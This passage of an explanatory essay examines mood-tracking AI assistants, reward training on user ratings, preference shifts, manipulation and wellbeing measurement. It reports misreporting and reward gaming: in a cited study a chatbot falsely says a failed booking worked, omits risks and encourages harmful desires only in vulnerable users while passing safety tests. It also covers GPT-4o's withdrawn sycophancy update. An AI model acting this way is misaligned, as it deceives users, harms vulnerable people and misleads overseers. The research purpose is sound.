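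Only 439 people, or 37.1%, answered the second survey. Including those who left would change the results if many of them had stopped using the chatbot and felt better, or had become too unwell to reply. The study observed people who had chosen how to use the service, and it didn't compare a version that tracked users with one that didn't. Its findings fit the concern that chatbots can weaken the influence of other people, but they don't establish it.

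### Which studies test tracking

| Study | Length | Random assignment | Comparison of tracking with less or no tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Yes | Memory of past chats or none |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | Yes | Memory, a survey profile or neither |
| Shimgekar and colleagues | 4 weeks | No | Ring data plus chat memory, or chat memory only |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Yes | None |
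| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Yes | None |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | 6 weeks | Yes | None |
| Quan and colleagues | 2 weeks | No, one group | None |
| Li and colleagues (fitness coach) | 6 weeks | No, everyone tried all versions | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 1 year | No | None |

Neither of the two randomised tests of memory made the most relevant comparison, between an assistant that keeps notes on mood and the same assistant with only those notes removed. Both versions would need the same instructions about personalising replies, since instructions alone seem to have affected people on the first day of the Google DeepMind experiment. The researchers would also have to decide in advance to analyse separately the people who were low or lonely at the start, because notes about low mood can have little effect on people who are never low.

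Such a trial would need roughly 8,000 people, about four times as many as Kirk and colleagues had, to find an effect half as big as the 0.07 they could detect, because the smallest detectable effect shrinks with the square root of the number of participants. A company whose assistant already keeps the notes could reach that many people much more easily than a university could.

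## Training on users' reactions, and the question of manipulation

The trials tested finished chatbots, but companies can also train the next version on people's reactions. So far, the assistant has used the woman's low mood only to shape its replies. If a company trains on her reactions, her rating of the reply or of her own mood could become the *reward*, the number that training pushes the model to increase.

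A company that rewards an AI system for satisfying a user can increase her satisfaction by giving her better answers or by changing what she wants to something easier to supply, which is a *preference shift*. Both raise the satisfaction score, so nobody can tell from the score alone which one happened.

### Two replies and one score

Suppose the woman asks the assistant about work every day and rates the reply from 0 to 10. The assistant can be honest, or it can just reassure her. For now she prefers honesty, but a day of reassurance leaves her wanting more of it, and a day of honesty brings her old preference back. These ratings are made up:

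| | Honest reply | Reassuring reply |
|---|---|---|
| With her present preferences | 6 | 4 |
| Once she has come to want reassurance | 3 | 8 |

A system trained only on the next rating will be honest, because 6 is more than 4. A system trained on the total over H days compares

always honest: 6H

always reassuring: 4 + 8(H − 1) = 8H − 4

Reassurance earns two points fewer than honesty on the first day and two more on each day after that, so the totals are equal after two days and reassurance is ahead from the third. Over 30 days, reassurance earns 236 points and honesty earns 180. But by the standards she started with, the 30 reassuring replies were worth only 120.

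This can happen without a plan to change her or a concept of what she wants. Training only has to test both habits on enough users and keep the one with the higher total.

### What recommender systems taught researchers

Much of the theory comes from research on systems that recommend news or videos, where the reaction is usually a click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the general problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. The term means a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. A program that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning to predict its users better, but also by making them more predictable or driving away the unpredictable ones.

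Such shifts aren't always bad. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers about collisions. If a warning works, the collision doesn't happen and the system's prediction turns out false. A mood tracker that predicted a bad week and helped the user avoid it would also make its own prediction false.

The obvious protection is to train only on the immediate result, as with the honest system above. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this is reliable. In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses between "cooperate" and "defect". Defecting scores half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A learner trained only on the current round should defect, and ordinary learners did.

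The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating. Each was still trained only on the current round, but the selection favoured those that had given up points earlier to improve their later situation. This has the same structure as the reassuring reply on day one, even though cooperation sounds harmless.

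A company does something similar when it tries several versions of an assistant on users and launches the one with the best ratings. This comparison is an inference, because the experiments didn't involve chatbots. In a simulated news service, selection also made predictions more accurate and moved users' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues built the influence on users into the simulation, so this experiment shows only that selection can amplify it. They also tried moving learners between environments, so that none would benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

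How easily could a system raise its ratings by changing tastes? Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, worked this out for users whose tastes move towards whatever they are shown and like. Let a be how well an item fits the user's taste, from −1 to 1. If the system shows the same item t times, then

1/a(t)² = 1 + (1 + η)^(−2t) · (1/a(0)² − 1)

Here η is how strongly each showing shifts the user's taste. If a user barely likes an item (a = 0.1) and η is 0.1, the fit rises to 0.25 after 10 showings, 0.87 after 30 and above 0.99 after 50. The system ends up with near-perfect ratings, though all it has learned about this user is that they didn't dislike the item.

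The formula leaves out boredom, but if tastes behave even roughly as it describes, high ratings are weak evidence that a system serves its users well. Dean and Morgenstern suggest the harder goal of showing people things they like while keeping their preferences about the same. They prove that a suitable mix of items can come close to this under certain conditions.

### A limit called "safe shifts"

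Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that companies estimate such changes before launching a recommender. Their method uses past choices to model how users' preferences change, then simulates the same users with the new system. It compares the result with *safe shifts*, changes that the designers trust not to be especially harmful. These could be no change, or the change that would occur if the recommender picked items at random, which stands in for having no recommender.

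The researchers tried this on simulated users. The table gives the average value of what each system showed them, according to three sets of preferences.

| System | Users' preferences at the time | Their original preferences | Preferences they would have had with random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the next click | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained on long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
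| Long-term, with a penalty for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

This repeats the woman's example on a larger scale. The long-term system scored best when its choices were judged by the preferences users had at each moment, but slightly below zero when they were judged by users' original preferences. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company that earns money from engagement might not accept.

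The researchers built the problem into the simulation by making users more predictable in certain regions of taste, so that the system would benefit from pulling them there. They note that nobody has measured how often harmful shifts happen in practice. The penalised system did well on the measures in the last two columns partly because its training goal included them.

Safe shifts in users are harder to define for a chatbot than for a video recommender, because randomly chosen videos can serve as a baseline but random replies don't make a conversation. Researchers would instead have to estimate how similar people change without an assistant, which requires an untracked comparison group that most trials lack.

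### Whose preferences should count?

The woman's 30 days of reassurance scored 236 points by one standard and 120 by another. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls a situation like this *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no single way of behaving is best by all the preferences the person could come to have. The paper compares eight rules for choosing what the AI should maximise.

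The table applies the rules to her example, assuming that her preferences would not change without the assistant and that a day without it is worth 5.5 to her whatever her preferences are.

| Rule | Preferences that judge the replies | What the assistant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those she has each day | Reassures | Changing her can pay |
| Final | Those she has at the end | Reassures | Changing her pays even more |
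| Initial | Those she starts with | Is honest | Can hold her to preferences she would outgrow |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the assistant | Is honest | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time | Those she has each day, but the assistant may not alter their course | Is honest | May leave it almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | Those she has now, for the next reply only | Is honest | Ignores delayed harm |
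| Privileged | One set that somebody declares correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every set she could come to have | Stays silent | Often allows only inaction |

The final-preferences rule is the most permissive because her approval at the end counts for all the earlier days too. It favors even a single reassuring reply, which she would afterwards rate 8, against 6 for an honest one. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this rule, because people judge a reply after it has had a chance to influence them.

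The last rule lets the assistant act only if every version of her would be at least as well off as without the assistant, which here means getting at least 5.5. Honest replies are worth only 3 to the version that wants reassurance, and reassuring replies are worth only 4 to the version that doesn't. No mixture of the two gives both versions 5.5.

Four rules lead the assistant to be honest here, but they give bad results in other cases. If the woman already craved reassurance when the company recorded her preferences, an assistant following the initial rule would keep reassuring her, and would steer her back toward wanting reassurance if she began to want honesty. The paper also adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition talks him into becoming one, and he hates the life.

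A short horizon doesn't solve the problem either. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a system trained on the next click will use it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon also allows training to reward slower forms of influence, as it did with reassurance from the third day.

The rules fail for the same reason. If a rule counts preferences the assistant can change, the assistant can gain by changing them. If it counts only preferences the assistant can't change, it also ignores changes for the better, which a tutor or a therapy chatbot is meant to bring about.

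The numbers don't show whether a change is good or bad. Suppose the reassuring reply were instead an exercise for anxiety, unpleasant on the first day (4) but valued by people who have got used to it (8). The calculation would be the same, but most people would want the assistant to suggest the exercise. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with other examples and conclude that someone has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic, because people help each other reasonably well without a theory of whose preferences count.

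### Training that singles out vulnerable users

The recommender experiments involved no language, whereas *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a chatbot learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, let it talk to new simulated users, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

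They ran this in four settings, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. In one, the chatbot had to book a trip with a tool that failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it for themselves, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had worked. In another, users asked for advice about trying something harmful, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. It usually agreed with users' political views from the start, and it came to agree with even the most extreme ones.

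The setting closest to mood tracking resembled therapy. Users described a harmful desire, such as returning to drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. Few real people would do that, so the researchers reduced the share of such "gameable" users. The chatbot read a short description of each user. These descriptions implied that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

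Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful desires while giving everyone else appropriate advice, because treating the two groups differently earns the highest reward. The model also learned to do this when the descriptions of users didn't say that anyone was gullible, as long as something distinguished the groups.

A user profile could supply such a cue, so a model could learn to soothe only the people whose profiles include a note like "has been feeling lonely". Nobody seems to have tested this with real profiles, but this behavior would need no new mechanism.

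The harm also didn't depend on a long horizon, since the simulated conversations had only one or two exchanges. In the woman's example, the system must first change what she wants, and the reward for doing so comes later. The gameable users already rewarded harmful replies, so the model only had to find those users.

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety training into every cycle. This did little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, but it raised the model's scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Second, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

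Standard tests also failed to detect the targeting. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model's sycophancy and toxicity scores were no different from the original model's. Harm to so few users barely changes a score averaged over typical users.

These results come from simulated users whom the researchers designed to reward bad replies, so they show what training can do if such people exist but don't measure how common they are. The models were small by current standards, although harmful behaviour also increased in the larger Gemma-2 models, up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models may be better at refusing, but they are probably also better at telling users apart.

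There is some evidence that real people reward misleading replies. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Both versions changed people's beliefs. People rated the version that argued for the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative, and came away with more trust in AI. A company that trained a chatbot on those ratings would be rewarding it for promoting conspiracy theories.

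In the same experiments, telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. This rule may have worked better than the filter in the booking experiment because a fixed rule about accuracy doesn't depend on what users enjoy.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

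OpenAI partly blames user feedback. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It says user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, which probably amplified the problem. But the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and changes to memory, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The account doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed.

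The company said it had seen cases in which the system's memory of a user made the effects of sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. This fits the mixed results of the later experiments with stored profiles.

Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to launch based on the users' reactions. Selection by ratings can go wrong even if the training reward is sound, because a company that launches whatever people like best is also optimising for their approval. OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good.

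An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users come to regret a reply, since their later ratings will reflect it, but not when the replies have changed what users want. In the woman's example, reassurance scores best on long-term satisfaction.

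The episode is the clearest public case of training on user reactions going wrong, but it supports only part of the theory. It shows a model becoming more agreeable after OpenAI rewarded it for users' approval. OpenAI doesn't report that the model singled out vulnerable people, or that users' preferences changed in the few days before the company withdrew it.

### When is adapting to a mood manipulation?

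*Manipulation* usually means influence that works covertly or by exploiting a weakness, rather than by giving reasons. These features don't always occur together, so whether a reply counts as manipulation can depend on which feature the definition stresses.

A man might ask an assistant whether he was wrong to shout at his only close friend for cancelling dinner. The assistant would tell most people that they owed the friend an apology, but because this man's profile describes him as lonely, it would tell him only that his reaction was understandable. The experiments with Reddit posts suggest that many models would soften their verdict in this way.

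If covertness is what matters, the reply is manipulative as long as he doesn't know that the note changed the answer. It would stop being manipulative if the assistant said, "I'm going easy on you because you've seemed lonely." One advantage of this account is that a company can fix the problem by telling the user. But it would also count ordinary tact as manipulation, since tact works best when nobody announces it. And it would miss a companion app that openly begs a lonely user not to log off, which most people would still call manipulative. It's also unclear whether a general notice in the settings that replies may reflect the user's mood would be enough.

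On an account based on vulnerability, the reply is manipulative if it exploits his loneliness. Responding to a weakness isn't always exploitation; large print, for example, helps people with poor eyesight. If the assistant uses a gentle tone so that he can bear to hear that he should apologise, it is accommodating him. If the soft verdict succeeds because he has nobody else to ask, and he loses a friend as a result, it looks much more like exploitation. The chatbot that encouraged only the gullible users is a clear case. But somebody still has to decide what is good for him, which the eight rules couldn't settle.

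Others look at how the influence works. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. The gentle tone passes this test if the assistant still explains why shouting was unfair. The soft verdict does worse, because the assistant withholds its reason for thinking he should apologise. Whether that omission counts as deception is debatable, but he can't weigh a reason he never hears. The distinction works less well for comfort, since a kind word to somebody who is crying gives no reasons either, and nobody would call it manipulative. A system can also mislead with reasons, as the simulated chatbot did by presenting only the true evidence that favoured the user's opinion.

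On the remaining account, whether a behaviour is manipulative depends on where it came from. The soft verdict would be manipulative if training produced it because lonely users reward such replies, whether or not they benefit. This account suits machines because it doesn't require anyone to have intended the effect, or the model to have intentions at all. Researchers can also test it by comparing the model before and after training on user reactions. An odd consequence is that the same words could be innocent coming from another company's assistant, if that company had made its model gentle on a psychologist's advice, even though the man would be equally likely to lose his friend.

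The accounts seem useful for different purposes. Asking about reasons makes the most sense for judging a single reply, because it distinguishes using a kind tone from leaving out the answer. The man can also check this himself by asking, "What would you say to someone else?" Incentives are a better guide to which systems should be inspected, since an outsider can't read millions of private chats but can ask a company what it rewards. If a model is trained on lonely users' approval, that is a good reason to inspect it, though it doesn't prove that any particular reply is manipulative.

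### How far covert influence goes

An influence can be manipulative without achieving much. Velez and colleagues, whose chatbot covertly argued against people's views on a universal basic income, also expressed their results as votes, counting anyone who supported paying everybody $1,500 a month as a yes. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7), while one open conversation moved it by 21 (interval 16.9 to 24.9). If covertness is what makes an influence objectionable, only the covert method is objectionable, even though it had little effect.

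Part of the explanation is that the covert chatbot raised the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, and typically used 54 words to do so, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. It had instructions to be restrained so that people wouldn't notice. People still rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the ordinary chatbot.

The researchers also told the chatbot to answer the same messages by arguing openly. A program that predicts which replies people prefer scored the open versions 0.41 standard deviations lower than the covert ones. Training on users' approval would therefore tend to discourage forceful political argument in everyday chats, so someone who wants to push an opinion on users has to work against users' preferences.

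That obstacle doesn't apply to flattery, because a softer answer is also the one a lonely person is likely to rate highly. The small effect in this experiment is therefore reassuring about hidden political campaigns, at least those that work only through a chatbot's instructions, but it is much weaker evidence about replies trained to please users.

European law covers the extreme cases. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if distorting people's behaviour is the aim or the effect, and if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The law doesn't mention loneliness, although a court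 might treat it as a social situation. A chatbot that encouraged dependent users to go back to drugs could well be illegal, while one that told a lonely man his outburst was understandable almost certainly wouldn't be.

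## Measuring wellbeing when the measurement affects the user

A company that trains its assistant on users' approval needs another way to find out whether those users are doing well. It can look at the ratings they give after a chat, send them questionnaires, run classifiers over their conversations, or record whether they come back. Some of these measurements may affect users. The assistant may also have changed what the measurements depend on, such as the standard users apply when they rate their mood or the words they use to describe it.

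### Ratings after a chat

Clicking thumbs-up takes a second and probably has little effect on users. But they usually click after the reply has affected them and before they know how the advice turned out.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) compares ratings with *disempowerment potential*, its term for the risk that a chat gives users false beliefs about reality, leads them to value judgments that aren't really theirs, or gets them to act against their own values. People can be harmed in these ways and still feel fine, so this risk isn't a measure of wellbeing, but it covers harms that a question about mood would miss.

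The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 classify 1.5 million conversations from one week on Claude.ai in December 2025, after a smaller model had filtered out irrelevant ones such as purely technical chats. The potential for distorted beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. An example would be a model confirming a user's delusion about a government plot. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. Severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Including moderate cases, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had some disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% for software development.

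To see how users felt about such chats, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers don't report ratings for severe cases alone.

Some conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. In the December sample, 0.048% showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% showed signs that a user had acted against their values. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and came back to write "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most of the users with false beliefs expressed no regret, because they still held the beliefs.

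The ratings followed the same pattern. Users rated conversations above average when they had adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs of distorted judgments or actions. The low ratings are less informative than they look, because one of the signs the classifier searched for was regret, and people who say they regret a chat are likely to rate it badly. Ratings therefore seem to detect harm that users have noticed. They miss false beliefs that users still hold, and regret that comes later, as when someone regrets a text message after two days and never returns to the conversation.

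High ratings also don't prove that users preferred the harmful replies, since nobody asked them to rate a better reply to the same message. People who bring personal problems to a chatbot may give higher ratings whatever the reply. But the pattern held within each topic, which makes that explanation somewhat less likely.

Another problem is that users choose when to rate. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This may be because Claude or its users changed. It may also be because improving models make fewer obvious mistakes for users to complain about, so personal conversations make up more of the rated ones even if they are no more common or harmful than before.

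### Questionnaires

A questionnaire can include direct questions about loneliness or sleep, and its timing doesn't have to depend on the last reply. Answering questions seems to have little effect on average mood, but people's answers can become less accurate with repetition. Stone and colleagues mention a study of adolescents in which reported time on social media agreed less and less with measured time as the questions were repeated.

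The assistant can also change the answers. If it has spent months describing the woman's tiredness as burnout, she may report more exhaustion on a questionnaire without being any more tired, because she now understands the question differently. Researchers have tried to correct for shifting standards by asking people at the end of a study to rate again how they were at the start. According to Stone and colleagues, this hasn't reduced the bias, and in one randomised study they cite, adding such questions altered people's other answers.

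A questionnaire may also measure the wrong thing. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 people in the United States aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, but they mostly disagreed with the statements on the existing scales for AI dependence. Their median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was the lowest possible, the same as for the other participants.

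Their own accounts suggest why the scales fit them badly. They described turning to a chatbot first for almost any question, handing over schoolwork and decisions, and feeling their abilities fade. One noticed their coding skills "begin to atrophy" after moving from writing code to reviewing it. Much of the research behind the scales concerns addiction and emotional attachment, but only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship.

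The month-long trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also used two of the scales to measure emotional dependence and problematic use. It may therefore have missed people who depend on ChatGPT for thinking rather than for comfort.

The scales still contain some information. People who called themselves dependent agreed more with several individual statements, such as "I rely too much on AI chatbots" (a median of 2 out of 4, compared with 1). A scale like this could show that one version of an assistant makes people more dependent than another, even if it can't reliably count dependent people. Some of the 74 may only have meant that they use chatbots a lot, in which case a low score could be correct. Milton and colleagues can't settle this with a single survey, but their results are a good reason to let people describe the problem in their own words before choosing a scale.

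### Classifiers that scan conversations

Using a classifier to analyze chats avoids the effects of asking users questions, although people who know that software scans their chats may write differently. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used 25 classifiers, each a set of instructions to a language model. Five look for broad themes, such as loneliness or dependence. If one detects its theme, narrower classifiers check for details, such as whether the user is seeking support or the assistant uses a pet name.

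The researchers ran the classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without any human reading them. They compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with heavy users, who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. In November 2024, 4,076 people from the two groups also answered a short survey.

The two groups gave similar survey answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but few people in either group did. The classifiers showed a larger difference, with heavy users triggering all of them more often and some more than twice as often. The survey may have missed the people with the most emotional conversations, because it was voluntary and appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones. Or the heavy users may have answered honestly, since someone can talk to ChatGPT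 about her feelings every night and still think of it as a tool.

For about 400 users, the researchers could compare survey answers directly with conversations. The two measures agreed better in this group, as people who called ChatGPT a friend also tended to trigger the classifiers more often. Even so, most heavy users hardly ever triggered most of the classifiers. About a tenth of these users accounted for a large share of the emotional conversations, and for a few people such conversations made up more than half of the total.

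A classifier's results can also change because the assistant has changed. Six of the narrower classifiers score the assistant's messages, not the user's. In the trial with the MIT Media Lab, a more engaging voice triggered these classifiers more often than a neutral voice did, but the users' own messages showed no such pattern. A company that combined the user and assistant scores would report more emotional use after giving its assistant a warmer personality, even if users behaved as before. Scoring only the user's messages is safer but doesn't fully solve the problem, because an assistant that often asks about feelings will receive more messages about them.

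In the trial, people told to discuss personal topics triggered more classifiers than people who could talk about anything. But after adjustment for time spent, they reported less emotional dependence and less problematic use, though more loneliness. Someone who saw only the classifier results would probably have misjudged which group was more dependent.

Who chooses to use a feature matters too. In a separate sample of ordinary ChatGPT use, voice conversations triggered most classifiers 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations. When Phang and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear sign that voice made users more emotional. They conclude that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice.

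Classifiers also make plain mistakes. In the study of Claude, a classifier meant to find users who treated the assistant as a superior also flagged users who made Claude call *them* "Master".

### Leaving, returning and saying goodbye

Apps record behaviour automatically, so a company can see that a user has stopped opening the app even if she doesn't understand her own feelings. It is harder to know why she stopped. She may have left because she felt better or because the assistant was useless, and people who come back every day may be getting help or losing touch with their friends. A measure based on how often people return would rate the product most successful with its heaviest users, who in the OpenAI and MIT trial reported a drop in socialising and a rise in emotional dependence.

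The assistant also influences this measure. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were more willing to return to a sycophantic chatbot, so a rise in return visits could reflect more flattery. How people use an assistant may be more informative than how long they use it. Milton and colleagues found that people who called themselves dependent used chatbots several times a day, while others used them several times a week. Session length didn't clearly distinguish the two groups.

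Kirk and colleagues used a more specific measure of behaviour. At the end of their month-long trial, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either finish at once or say goodbye to the chatbot first. Pay was fixed, so those who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. Forty-four percent said goodbye, and they reported more sadness about the end of the conversations than the rest (65.6 against 35.9 out of 100).

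Two measures gave different results here, too. Relationship-seeking chatbots made people sadder about the end, but they didn't significantly raise the share who said goodbye, because many people with the coldest chatbot also said goodbye. Of these, 15.8% felt more negative about the chatbot afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for any other version. Some may have said goodbye out of curiosity or politeness rather than attachment. A choice that takes time is harder to make carelessly than a rating, but it isn't necessarily easier to interpret.

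### What a month-long trial mixes together

Researchers can't avoid these problems just by following people for longer, because longer trials usually ask more questions. Kirk and colleagues compared people who talked to a chatbot for a month with a separate group who had one session of 30 to 40 minutes and a follow-up survey about a month later. The monthly participants had about 20 conversations, rated the chatbot after each one, and filled in a questionnaire about attachment every Friday. Those who discussed emotional topics also rated their mood before and after every conversation, so each gave about 40 mood ratings.

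Any difference between these groups could come from the conversations, from the questions, or from taking part in a study every weekday. Participants also weren't randomly assigned to the groups. The single-session group and the people who had a month of emotional conversations had nearly equal emotional health. The conversations and the questions may have had no effect, or the conversations may have improved emotional health by 0.05 standard deviations while the mood ratings worsened it by the same amount.

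Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to warmer or colder chatbots, and to chatbots with or without memory. Everyone answered the same questions, so any effect of the questions should cancel out when the groups are compared, unless the questions affected people differently depending on the chatbot. For example, rating their mood might make people pay more attention to a warm reply.

People were also randomly assigned to emotional or political topics, but the two groups answered different questions. Those who talked about politics rated their support for a policy and how informed they felt, instead of their mood. The gap of 0.06 standard deviations in emotional health therefore combines the effect of the topic with that of some 40 mood ratings. The ratings are probably not the main cause, since Ottenstein and colleagues found that students' average mood was about the same whether they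 were asked three or nine times a day. But a simple comparison of 313 students in two groups would usually detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more, five times the gap here.

The OpenAI and MIT trial has a similar weakness. Every participant used ChatGPT, answered questions after each daily session and got a weekly questionnaire. On average, participants ended the month less lonely but socialising less. The trial had no group that didn't use a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT, the questions or something else caused either change. The researchers first measured emotional dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so they couldn't detect any change during the days when ChatGPT's voice mode was new to most participants. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study, and those who left may well have been the ones who found it a burden.

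People who socialised little at the start used ChatGPT slightly more, and heavier use went with a decline in socialising. Yet those who started with little social contact tended to gain some. Phang and colleagues suggest this is regression to the mean, which can hide a harmful effect on the people a company is most worried about.

### Designs that separate asking from assisting

French and colleagues advise researchers to consider reactions to measurement before a trial starts, because they are hard to correct afterwards. In many trials the bias will be small enough to ignore. They list several warning signs, including repeated measurement, self-reports, immediate feedback of results, and treatments that involve self-monitoring. A trial of an assistant that tracks moods could easily have all four.

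Two recommendations for trials are to measure every group in the same way and to avoid measurements that resemble the treatment. These conflict when the trial tests a mood-tracking assistant. If the comparison group also rates its mood every evening, it receives part of the treatment, and the results no longer show the benefit or harm of the check-ins. If it doesn't, researchers measure one group more than the other.

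The *Solomon four-group design* deals with this by varying the questions and the treatment independently. Half of the participants get the tracking assistant and half an ordinary one. Within each half, chance decides who also answers questions at the start. Everyone answers at the end. The average wellbeing scores in this example, out of 100, are invented:

| | Tracking assistant | Ordinary assistant | Difference |
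|---|---|---|---|
| Questions at the start | 62 | 57 | 5 |
| No questions at the start | 58 | 56 | 2 |
| Difference | 4 | 1 | 3 |

A conventional trial would include only the people in the first row and report that tracking improves wellbeing by 5 points. But among people who hadn't answered questions beforehand, tracking improved it by only 2 points. The questions alone added 1 point, and combining them with tracking added 3 points beyond their separate effects. Perhaps answering made people think about their mood and so get more out of the assistant. Most users of a real product never fill in a researcher's questionnaire, so 2 points is the better prediction for them.

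The disadvantage of this design is that it needs many participants. The 3 points in the corner are a difference between two differences, and their standard error is twice that of the average effect of tracking. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20, a trial needs about 5,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting those 3 points, compared with about 1,400 for an average effect of the same size. French and colleagues recommend the design only when there are several reasons to suspect a serious bias.

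A company can get some of the same information by randomly varying how often it asks users about their mood. Suppose it asks some daily, some weekly and some only at the end, and gives half of each group the tracking assistant. If final wellbeing is the same at every frequency, the questions probably don't matter much. The group asked only at the end is essential, because a few questions may have as much effect as many.

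Another option is to ask everyone only at the end. French and colleagues suggest this for large, simple trials, which can rely on chance to make the groups similar at the start. This removes the influence of earlier answers but makes the trial less precise. If starting scores have a correlation r with final scores, leaving them out increases the number of people needed by a factor of

1 / (1 − r²)

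Without a baseline survey, a study needs more participants to reach the same precision, about twice as many if baseline and final scores have a correlation of 0.7. It is also harder to study people who were lonely or depressed at the start, though researchers could identify some of them from existing health records, with their consent.

The simplest way to measure the effects of memory is with a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group of users whose assistant has no memory. Comparing users who switch memory off with those who keep it wouldn't work, because the two groups probably differ in other ways, such as how much they worry about privacy. The company should randomly assign people when they first sign up, because taking memory away from someone who has relied on it for a year would measure the effect of losing it. To test the effect of notes about mood, the company would withhold only those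 notes.

Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about any experiment on their emotional wellbeing and opt in to it. This seems right, but it means a company can't quietly run such a holdout on everybody, and volunteers may differ from other users.

A *micro-randomised trial* repeats the random choice many times for the same person. Each time the woman asks for advice, the system could randomly include or omit the note about her low mood in the model's input. With 300 users making 40 such requests each, researchers would have 12,000 random choices to analyse. They could then compare what the same people did after replies generated with and without the note, such as whether they applied for a job. If the researchers also want to ask how she feels, they can separately randomise whether that question follows the reply, which separates its effect from that of the note.

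This design is best at finding short-lived effects. If the note makes her a little less confident each time and the effect lasts for weeks, she will still be less confident when she gets replies without the note, and the comparison will underestimate the harm. A holdout that lasts several months is better at detecting slow changes. Since nobody knows how long these effects last, a company would ideally use both designs.

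### When the score becomes the target

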